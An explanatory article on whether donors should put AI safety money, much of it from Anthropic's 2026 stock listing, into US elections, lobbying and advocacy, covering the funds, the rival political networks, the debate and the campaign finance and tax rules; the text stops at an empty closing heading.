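# Political and advocacy spending as a large-scale use of AI safety money

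## The money, the routes into politics and the groups that use them

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies fund part of this effort, and private donors fund much of the rest. Most of the donors' money has gone to technical research, policy analysis and training for new researchers. In recent years some donors have also tried to change AI laws by funding election campaigns, lobbying and public advocacy. Donors now disagree about whether to spend a much larger share on politics.

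The disagreement has become pressing because many likely donors will soon have far more to give. They own shares in frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and above all Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI staff who worried about safety founded Anthropic five years ago. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, many of its founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial uses of money and time.

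### How much money, and when

Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). Anthropic's founders, its staff and the company itself have promised their largest gifts in stock, so the value of those gifts depends on the share price.

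The company's own contribution is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total before the listing. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned company, so unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Anthropic has said it will not use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving. The fund can therefore affect politics only indirectly. If it pays for work that other donors would have funded, those donors have more left for campaigns.

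Employees are a second source of money. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Those shares are worth about $139 billion at the listing price, which puts the pledge at about $112 billion. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record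 $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) put the founders' stakes at nearly $150 billion, which would make the pledge worth close to $120 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could lawfully give nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the other very large holder. It owns 26% of OpenAI, which had not yet gone public when Anthropic did.

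| Pool | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company match | $66 billion at $83 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Part around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | $220 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation | Depends on a listing or private sales |

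The Anthropic rows total about $248 billion, or roughly a sixth of the company. This is a little less than the fifth of its shares that Anthropic says it and its people will dedicate to public benefit.

The dates in the last column come from lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling for a period after a listing. Most Anthropic shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to 365, though well-timed quarterly results could shorten both periods. Anthropic listed about two weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections, so the new fortunes played almost no part in that campaign. The money will be available well before the 2028 presidential election.

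The best-known estimate of the yearly flow predates the listing. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who heads public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($220 billion), the Anthropic founders' pledge ($90 billion) and Anthropic employees' charitable accounts ($60 billion). In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) assumed that the holders would spend 10% of this $370 billion each year, or $37 billion. By her figures, foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year. She estimated that the flow would approach $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%. Americans give about $600 billion a year to all charities.

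Press reports often pair her number with a figure of roughly $40 billion from Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In the interview Smith (2026) published as *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger was working out what follows if donors "spend as fast as Nan modeled", not making a separate estimate. The listing has since raised one of her inputs. Her 10% rule, applied to the Anthropic rows of the table, now gives about $25 billion a year from that company alone, up from $15 billion in May.

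The 10% is the weakest part of the calculation. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy Americans have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of new fortunes. On $370 billion, that would be $4–6 billion a year. But his rate describes private fortunes, and a foundation already owns more than half of Ransohoff's total, so the true figure should be well above that if the valuations hold. Reich also said her estimate might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have little reason to save their gifts for later.

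Much of the employees' money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors take the tax deduction when they pay in and recommend grants whenever they like. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put the total in American accounts at over $300 billion, with about a quarter paid out each year. Reich objects to such figures because the industry publishes no numbers for individual accounts, so the average can hide many that sit untouched for decades.

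These sums cover all causes, and the donors have not settled their priorities. Global health and animal welfare charities are courting the same people, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If a tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year; a fiftieth would bring it $740 million. Both estimates also depend on two share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, observed that money for independent scrutiny of the labs now rises and falls with the labs' valuations. A law that slowed the labs would therefore probably shrink the fortunes funding the campaign for it.

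### What the field can use now

Coefficient Giving is the largest established funder in the area. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, as Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Those totals include other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, so its spending on AI safety is less than these amounts. One of its larger safety grants, $36 million in November 2025, went to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. Ransohoff's $37 billion would pay for a thousand grants of that size every year, but there are far fewer than a thousand organisations like Redwood.

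Safety research lacks experienced researchers and managers more than it lacks money. A project needs somebody who can choose a problem worth working on, tell a real result from an artefact and supervise junior colleagues, and these skills take years to acquire. The frontier labs compete to hire the same few people. A funder can double a team's grant quickly, but the team cannot double its senior staff as fast, and if it hires rapidly its best researchers spend their days on interviews and line management. Ransohoff sees the same shortage of founders and operators across philanthropy, and judges that existing organisations are "orders of magnitude" short of what the new money would need. Berger told Smith that even the government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. These are funders' accounts, not measurements, and more money does help somewhat because it buys computing power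 and higher salaries. Still, research seems unlikely to absorb several billion dollars a year soon.

Other fields are less limited in how much money they can use. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* claims that work on global poverty could use $50 billion a year well. A charity that sends cash to poor households can reach more of them without first training scientists. Politics has some of the same flexibility, since a campaign can buy several million dollars of television time in a week. That makes it an obvious candidate for money that research cannot use, although the ease of spending is not evidence of what the spending achieves.

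### Routes and vehicles

Donors who want to influence AI policy have six main routes:

- Hard money goes directly to a candidate's campaign, and the law caps what each donor may give.
- A super PAC, a kind of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, provided that it neither gives to them nor coordinates with them.
- Lobbying means paying staff or outside firms to press lawmakers and officials on particular bills and rules.
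- A ballot measure puts a proposed law or question directly to voters, and donors can pay both for the signatures that qualify it and for the campaign that follows.
- Issue advertising tries to change what the public thinks about AI without asking anyone to vote for a candidate.
- Movement groups recruit members and volunteers who protest, call legislators' offices and attend hearings.

Uncoordinated election spending by super PACs and others is legally called independent expenditure. Astroturf campaigns imitate movement groups, in that they are presented as popular but directed by a few funders.

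The type of organisation that spends the money determines how it can be used in politics. A 501(c)(3), named after a clause of the US tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit, which may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, pools small, capped contributions and gives them to candidates as hard money. Anthropic formed a PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026, and Anthropic employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

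These categories considerably reduce how much of the headline sums could go to politics. Whatever employees have put into donor-advised funds is already charitable money, and the Public Benefit Fund has ruled out political spending. The founders have more freedom with their personal wealth. Even if they fulfil their pledge and give all the pledged money to charities, they would keep a fifth of their shares, worth about $28 billion at the listing price, to spend as they like within the legal limits on each route.

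### The main groups

Two networks oppose each other in American elections. One of them, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs that began work in August 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours light national rules for AI and federal preemption, under which a national rule would override state laws on the same subject.

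Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set it up, and it includes a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and super PACs. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that none of it influence the election of any candidate. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic argued that opponents of AI safeguards had vast resources and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. The company is thus a source of AI safety money, through its shareholders, and also a political donor with a commercial stake in the rules.

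Guardrails Alliance also wants firmer limits on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy nonprofit whose president is Carson, lobbies Congress and federal agencies for AI safeguards.

Coefficient Giving is a funder and runs no campaigns under its own name. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It now also serves other donors, who gave over $200 million through it in 2025, Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger said he expected the new AI donors as a whole to defer somewhat to organizations like his, but well under 50 percent. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for roughly half of their money, will decide for itself. Some of the other donors may listen some of the time, and others may not listen at all. Coefficient's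 view of political spending will therefore influence how the money is used but won't determine it.

PauseAI relies almost entirely on volunteers. It started in the Netherlands in 2023 and has spread to other countries, including the United States. It calls for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe, which goes well beyond the disclosure and testing rules that Public First and Anthropic support.

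## Five views on putting AI safety money into politics

Safety donors, campaign finance reformers and the AI industry's own political staff have publicly debated whether large political gifts would make AI safer. Their arguments fall into five broad positions, though some writers hold parts of more than one.

### Politics is the best large outlet

Supporters of political giving argue that much of what safety research can achieve depends on political outcomes. A safety technique helps only at the labs that choose to use it, and a lab that fears falling behind competitors may drop a technique that makes its models slower or more expensive. A law can require every lab to use the technique, including those that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

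Supporters also think politics gets too little money for reasons unrelated to its value. *Coming Around To Political Donations* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) argued that the law keeps most charitable money away from candidates and sets the same cap on hard-money donations for billionaires as for everyone else. Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist donor who works in biosecurity, concluded that his modest, uncommitted income could fill a gap that the largest funders cannot. He now thinks political gifts should be his main form of giving, and he follows the recommendations of a working group set up by Eric Neyman. Neyman's estimate of what a gift could achieve had earlier helped persuade him to back one congressional candidate.

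A similar argument favours advocacy nonprofits over research charities. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. She cannot deduct the first $25,000 (0.5% of her income), and she saves 35% of the remaining $975,000 in federal tax, which is $341,250. The gift therefore costs her $658,750, the same as giving that amount to a 501(c)(4) without a deduction. Supporters believe the smaller gift would often do more good, because foundations and donor-advised funds seldom pay for lobbying.

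Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in October 2025 that an AI industry super PAC can frighten a whole legislature by defeating a few candidates. Its advertisements need not mention AI, since they can attack a candidate on whatever voters dislike most. But he also thought American political spending was small enough that a committed group could resist. If a thousand effective altruists each gave $7,000, the legal maximum for one candidate, they would raise $7 million in hard money, which he described as about as much as anyone can raise for anything. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* likewise suggested that such gifts could be the safety side's hidden strength in 2026.

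Public First describes its purpose similarly. Its spokesman Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez told The New Republic that the subject was "too important a conversation to let a few billionaires decide" (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*). *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian-language report, summarises a memo the group wrote after the midterms about its next aims. Public First wants federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own, and it plans to make AI an issue in the 2028 elections, from the presidency down to state legislatures.

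On this view, a campaign can succeed even when its candidate loses. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in June 2026 after Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the money spent defending Bores had undermined the attempt to intimidate other lawmakers. Deterrence depends on whether legislators expect help when the industry attacks them, and that depends partly on appearances. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* noted that Public First had looked like a more credible counterweight when the press wrongly assumed it could spend Anthropic's first $20 million on races.

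Safety donors also would not have to match the industry's spending. Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a poorer network can offset a richer one because each additional political dollar has less effect than the one before. For example, if influence grew with the square root of spending, a group with 40% of its rival's money would have about 63% of its rival's influence.

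### Worth doing, but soon full

The same declining returns would apply to safety money. If Public First's first $50 million does far more than its third $50 million, a donor with billions to give cannot expect the money to achieve as much per dollar as it did early on.

Anton Leicht gave the most detailed account of where the limit lies in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on AI politics. He argued that a group first has to get politicians to care, by finding a message that suits them and giving them enough reason to stick to it under industry pressure, and then has to get them elected. A well-funded group can do the first with a handful of lawmakers and perhaps a presidential candidate. Any further money goes into winning elections, where he thinks the returns are poor. He cited the Bores race, in which $19 million was not enough to elect a charismatic candidate in a primary that few voters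 followed closely.

He therefore wants donors to reach the first threshold in as many political camps as possible before they spend much on the second. Few organisations can help them do this. By his count, Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and most use similar tactics. A new group needs time to hire senior staff whom politicians already trust, build a record of spending and test its messages.

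Kaufman's experience suggests that good candidates are also scarce. His first large political gift went to Carrick Flynn, who had a background in pandemic preparedness. Flynn lost his race, and Kaufman didn't think lack of money was the reason. Kaufman concluded that a candidate should already have shown some appeal to voters, for instance by winning local office. For the next few years he found nobody he thought worth supporting.

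Hard money can also absorb only a limited amount. If each of Alexander's thousand donors gave the maximum to ten candidates, the total would be $70 million. Ransohoff estimated the new AI philanthropy at $37 billion a year, more than 500 times as much. Even donors who fully accepted Kaufman's case would have to put nearly all of the money elsewhere.

Choosing an adviser may be another bottleneck. Ian Turner, replying to Kaufman, said that giving well in politics was much harder than following the recommendations of GiveWell, which rates global health charities. Kaufman answered that evaluators have to make hard judgements in every field, including his own. Turner said his difficulty was choosing an evaluator. He could check GiveWell's reasoning because it is published, but political advisers have to keep much of their most important information private, so an outsider has little basis for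 choosing among them.

Some safety advocates already describe themselves as "not capital constrained", according to McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. To increase how much money advocates can use, Leicht urges future donors to announce now what they would fund, and established funders to start recruiting and testing messages before the money arrives. Funders would have to give up some control, because he expects experienced operatives to listen to them on policy and ignore them on tactics.

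### It backfires

Critics in this camp worry that political donations could leave the cause worse off than if donors had stayed out. Leicht is again the most useful source. He wants the money spent, but thinks it will do harm if it passes through only a few visible groups.

His main concern is that spending provokes counter-spending. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to defeat them, both to keep an advocate out of Congress and to claim the victory. He also believes an opponent can derail a campaign with a fraction of its budget by drawing attention to who is paying. Eth similarly claimed that the poorer side has an advantage. That favoured Public First while Leading the Future had more money, but the advantage may pass to the industry once Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares.

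The fights also scare off politicians who might have been sympathetic. According to Leicht, congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking any position on AI. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would have turned the strongest state safety rules into federal law in exchange for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan because of the preemption clause. Leicht fears other legislators will conclude that if they propose a compromise on AI safety, the safety side will attack them.

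Leicht also worries about safety groups' allies. The groups joined labour unions, child safety organisations and populists of both parties to stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. Few of these allies would accept preemption of state laws in return for rules on the most advanced models, so the coalition is good at blocking bills but poorly suited to negotiating them. He calls it left-of-center and thinks it leaves AI safety vulnerable if Republicans write the law.

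Donating to politicians can hurt researchers' careers. Hard-money donations are public, and Alexander warned his readers that gifts to Democrats might make it harder to work in a Republican administration. If many safety researchers have such records, officials may discount their technical findings as partisan. Alexander thinks the movement has already suffered one setback of this sort. People linked to the crypto exchange FTX led its early political work, and the company's collapse in 2022 "poisoned the well" for later efforts.

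Opponents of the AI safety movement say a backlash against it has begun. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile opinion piece, claimed in September 2026 that calls to slow AI development had roused a powerful coalition against the movement. The piece was more about public advocacy than donations, and its author had an incentive to make the coalition sound large. Wariness among potential allies is better evidence of a backlash. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* cited a New York Times report that House Democrats' main super PAC had discouraged AI groups from spending in one competitive Colorado race.

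Defenders of the 2026 spending answer that Leading the Future would have attacked its targets anyway. According to Leicht, they argue that staying out would have given the industry a reputation for ending political careers at will.

### Large private donors are the wrong source

Campaign finance reformers object to the money whichever side it supports. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as part of "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors that has given over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. The center, an election law nonprofit, argues that such donors influence who can run for office, how candidates campaign and what they do once elected. It argues that ordinary voters cannot compete with them, so voters' concerns come second even when the donors are sincere.

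The center calls for fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside spending truly independent of candidates and, eventually, an end to the legal framework of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way to unlimited corporate election spending. It does not want a better balance between rival donors. The center oversimplifies the AI donors' motives when it describes all of the money as an effort to elect friendly candidates, since Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts that way.

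Reformers are less united about what to do in the meantime. The consumer watchdog Public Citizen has described super PACs modelled on the crypto industry's as "corporate supremacist", according to a report in The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would rather none of these PACs existed, but since the current Supreme Court will not remove them, he prefers to have some money on the side of regulation. However, Gallagher's *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (2026) warned Democrats against companies that help fund safety work while hoping to shape the rules that will govern them.

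Secrecy about donors strengthens the objection. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised groups that demand openness from AI developers while obscuring some of their own donors. It acknowledged that hiding who is influencing an election carries very different dangers from hiding the risks of a powerful technology.

Some safety advocates object more narrowly to money from people who own shares in the labs. They argue that even employees acting in good faith give to groups that seem sensible to them, and that their judgment is shaped partly by colleagues with the same employer and financial interests. Groups whose proposals Anthropic could accept would then grow, while groups that want to halt its work, such as PauseAI, would get little. After some years the larger groups would depend on this money and might hesitate to recommend a rule that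 hurt the company. A medical institute that depends on a drug maker's grants has a similar problem, even if its staff are honest and the drugs work.

The reply is that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree about AI policy, and that some of them will fund its critics. If groups that want binding limits on the labs end up receiving a reasonable share of the new money, the concern is probably overstated. Until that is clear, a donor who takes the concern seriously could deliberately support organisations that want to restrain her own employer.

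### Safety money is itself a special interest

Leading the Future and its allies see the dispute as one between two well-funded interests that want different rules, not between an industry and the public. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that they back candidates committed to a national framework that creates American jobs and protects users (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

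David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, has argued the economic case most forcefully. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he worries America could lose the AI race to China if companies have to follow 1,200 different state laws. He also regards much of the safety campaign as regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

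The argument behind the charge is that testing and reporting rules cost roughly the same for a large lab as for a small one, so they take up more of the small lab's budget and keep some potential competitors from starting. The donors who lobby for the rules own shares in an established lab and so gain from the rules, whether or not they intend to. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, which he associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

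Sacks has said that loss of control and widespread unemployment are legitimate concerns, but that safety advocates describe them with unjustified alarm. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks thinks a few rich donors have manufactured much of the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in the same article that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers those donors talk about.

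The charge of shared funding has some force. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter sympathetic to Sacks, pointed out that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is associated with a fund that supports several safety groups. Such ties are a reason to ask who pays for an argument, but they don't make the argument wrong. The same question applies to Leading the Future, whose main donors have large investments in AI.

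The coalition also argues that regulation needs broad support in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party usually has that many seats. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said in a statement after the midterms that anyone serious about regulation "should focus on a broad coalition for action", according to a syndicated story on NDTV Profit. Leicht, who does not support light regulation of the most advanced models, also concludes from the 60-vote requirement that regulation needs a broad coalition.

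Hunt's advice suits his side because a group that wants no new rules needs only 41 senators to block a bill. But preemption also needs 60 votes, and until Congress acts, states can keep regulating AI, which the industry coalition wants to prevent. Each side may therefore need the other's votes to pass the federal law it wants most, which was the logic of the Trahan–Obernolte draft.

### The questions in dispute

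Supporters and sceptics of political spending could settle much of their disagreement with better evidence on four questions. Campaign Legal Center's objection would remain, and it would be more serious if the money were shown to work.

- Does the money change outcomes? It could do so by winning elections or by making sitting legislators bolder, and a network might fail at one and succeed at the other. Leicht doubts that either side can buy much once voters care about AI, because by then a politician's position matters more than the advertising.
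- Where does it change them? Kaufman favours capped gifts to individual candidates, while others would pay for lobbying, a national network or new groups in each political camp. A donor can think television advertising in congressional races nearly worthless and still see great value in a state legislature.
- What does it provoke? Calvin and Leicht looked at the same Bores primary and drew nearly opposite conclusions about its effect on other politicians. The relevant figure is the opposition that safety money caused, and Leading the Future had announced its plans before Public First existed.
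- At what sum does it stop helping? Eth's argument that returns decline says nothing about how fast they decline. If they fall sharply after $100 million, politics can take only a small part of the new fortunes. If good organisations can multiply before 2028, it could take much more.

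## What the law allows each kind of money to do

Federal law determines how much of the new AI money can be spent on elections and how much each dollar buys.

### Gifts to candidates

An individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the maximum for one candidate was $7,000.

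The Supreme Court removed the overall cap on one person's gifts to all candidates in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), but a donor who gave $7,000 to one candidate in each of the roughly 470 congressional races of 2026 would still have given only $3.3 million. Federal law also bans contributions in another person's name, so she could not pay friends to give more for her. The amount of hard money a group can raise therefore depends more on its number of donors than on their wealth, which is why safety donors pooled their capped gifts in 2026.

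An ordinary PAC such as AnthroPAC can eventually give a candidate more than an individual can. Once it has existed for six months, has more than 50 donors and has supported at least five candidates, its limit rises to $5,000 per candidate per election.

Candidates pay less for television than super PACs do. Under section 315(b) of the Communications Act, a station may charge a candidate no more than its lowest price for the same class and amount of time during the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Outside groups pay the market price, which is high in October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the outside price at "multiple times" the candidate's. *Super PACs are getting a terrible deal on campaign ads* (VanderMey, 2015) quoted a Kantar Media researcher who thought super PACs were paying triple and might pay ten times as much near the election. At triple the price,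 a $7,000 gift to a candidate buys as much airtime as $21,000 given to a super PAC. The rule does not cover online advertising, mail or canvassing.

The discount makes hard money more valuable, but not enough to match unlimited money. A commenter on Transformer compared $880,000 in hard money with the $25 million that super PACs had spent on AI-related races, which is about 28 times as much.

### Independent and coordinated spending

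The Supreme Court drew the legal distinction between giving and spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It let Congress cap gifts to candidates, since a large gift might buy a favour, but struck down caps on what individuals spend independently. Congress still barred corporations and unions from spending their own funds to elect candidates. The Court ended that ban in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt, whoever pays for it.

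Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the government had no reason to cap those gifts at $5,000 a year. Super PACs grew out of that decision. Companies may also give to super PACs, but federal contractors may not, which matters for labs that sell to the government. A contractor's executives may still give their own money.

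All of this depends on the spending being independent. The FEC treats spending as coordinated when a group makes it "in cooperation, consultation or concert with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. Campaigns get around much of this restriction by posting video footage and preferred messages on public web pages, where friendly super PACs can find them.

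Political parties could once coordinate spending with their own candidates only up to a limit, which in 2026 was $65,300 for most House candidates and between $130,600 and $4,071,800 for Senate candidates, depending on the state. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down these limits in *NRSC v. FEC*, which Republican party committees had brought, and overruled its own 2001 decision. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court accepts restrictions on campaign finance only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts or the appearance of it. The Court thought that disclosure, caps on gifts and the rules against earmarking already did this.

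The ruling did not change the caps on gifts to parties. In the law firm memo *NRSC v. FEC*, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to remain popular for that reason. An individual may give $44,300 a year to the general account of each of a party's three national committees, or $132,900 a year per party. A gift earmarked for a particular candidate counts toward the donor's $3,500 limit for that candidate. Parties also lost access to cheaper airtime for the advertisements they can now coordinate freely. The Federal Communications Commission extended the candidate rate to such advertisements in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned the extension in August.

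The ruling helps donors who can write cheques of tens of thousands of dollars, but it changes little for somebody with $100 million to spend.

### Charities, foundations and donor-advised funds

A 501(c)(3) charity may not back candidates, even in a small way, and can lose its tax exemption if it does. A safety charity may publish a study showing that a bill would leave dangerous models untested, and it may register voters without regard to party. Voter guides are riskier, because a guide that compares candidates on AI alone can count as taking sides.

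The law measures a charity's lobbying in one of two ways. The traditional test allows lobbying so long as it is no "substantial part" of a charity's work, and neither Congress nor the courts have turned that phrase into a firm percentage. Most public charities can instead elect to use section 501(h) of the tax code, which gives a dollar allowance:

| Charity's annual spending | Share it may use for lobbying |
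|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million |

A charity reaches the $1 million lobbying cap when it spends $17 million a year, and a larger budget does not raise its allowance. Congress did not index the cap to inflation. The sliding scale also favours small organisations: ten unaffiliated charities that each spend $1.5 million a year may together spend $2.25 million on lobbying, while a single charity that spends $15 million may spend $900,000. No more than a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

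The definition of lobbying under 501(h) is fairly narrow, covering communications that take a position on specific legislation. Comments to a federal agency on a proposed rule do not count, and neither does nonpartisan analysis that sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. Much of what AI policy institutes do therefore falls outside the lobbying cap.

A charity can spend its lobbying allowance on ballot measures. Citizens voting on a measure act as the legislature, so tax regulations treat an appeal to them as direct lobbying, like a letter to a senator. The charity can therefore openly ask for a yes vote and use its whole allowance, not only the quarter available for grassroots lobbying. The lobbying rules apply once petitioners start collecting the signatures the state requires to qualify a measure.

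Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have no such allowance. Section 4945 of the tax code taxes a foundation 20% of whatever it spends on lobbying or on influencing an election, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the mistake. Foundations can still pay for nonpartisan analysis and give general support to public charities that lobby, as long as they do not earmark the grants for lobbying. These general support grants are the main way foundation money helps to change laws.

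The charity that sponsors a donor-advised fund owns the money in it, so if it paid a campaign or a super PAC, the charity itself would be intervening in an election, which the law forbids. Sending the money through an advocacy nonprofit does not avoid this restriction, because the tax code requires a sponsor that makes a grant to a non-charity to ensure the recipient spends it on charitable purposes. If the sponsor does not, the grant is subject to a 20% tax. Many sponsors refuse to make such grants.

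The gift is also irrevocable, so an employee who wants some of her Anthropic shares to pay for election work has to keep those shares out of it. The same ban on backing candidates covers the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

### What an advocacy nonprofit may do

A 501(c)(4)'s lobbying has to relate to its purpose. Its primary activity must be promoting social welfare, which does not include work for or against candidates, so election work has to stay secondary. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never said what share of spending can go to election work, but lawyers commonly advise clients to keep it below half.

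Under that reading, a gift that can't be used on elections still raises the amount a group can spend on them from other donors' money. Anthropic, for example, barred Public First Action from using a $40 million gift on elections. If the group spent all of it on lobbying and issue advertising, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep election spending under half of its total.

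### One million dollars in shares

Suppose the donor from the earlier tax example, who earns $5 million a year, holds $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing and that she has owned for more than a year. If she sold them, she would owe 23.8% federal tax on the gain (20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% surtax on investment income) and keep $762,000. The last column of the table shows how much worse off each gift leaves her than if she sold the shares and kept the money.

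| Route | Recipient gets | Tax on the gain | Deduction saves her | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives shares to a charity | $1,000,000 | None | $341,250 | $420,750 |
| Gives shares to a 501(c)(4) | $1,000,000 | None at the time of the gift | Nothing | $762,000 |
| Sells, gives cash to a super PAC | $762,000 | $238,000 | Nothing | $762,000 |

So each dollar received costs her about 42 cents at the charity, 76 cents at the 501(c)(4) and a full dollar at the super PAC. Giving the shares directly to the super PAC would not reduce her tax, because section 84 of the tax code treats a gift of appreciated property to a political organisation as a sale. She would still owe the $238,000. A donor in California could also owe state tax of up to 13.3% on a sale.

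An article in Transformer suggested that political gifts carry tax benefits, and a commenter replied that they carry none. The commenter is right about cash and campaign donations, but giving appreciated shares to a 501(c)(4) can have a tax benefit, as the table shows.

Most of the 501(c)(4)'s advantage disappears when the money goes to elections. Under section 527(f), an exempt organisation that spends on candidates pays 21% tax on its investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller. Investment income includes the gain from selling donated shares. If the group sells the donor's shares and spends $400,000 on candidate advertisements that year, it owes about $84,000. It can spend the other $600,000 on lobbying untaxed. For a donor with large gains, the tax code favours lobbying over electioneering even within a single organisation.

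Giving shares away saves less tax for staff who received them as restricted stock. They paid income tax when the shares vested, so only the growth since then is taxable on a sale.

### Employees who are not citizens

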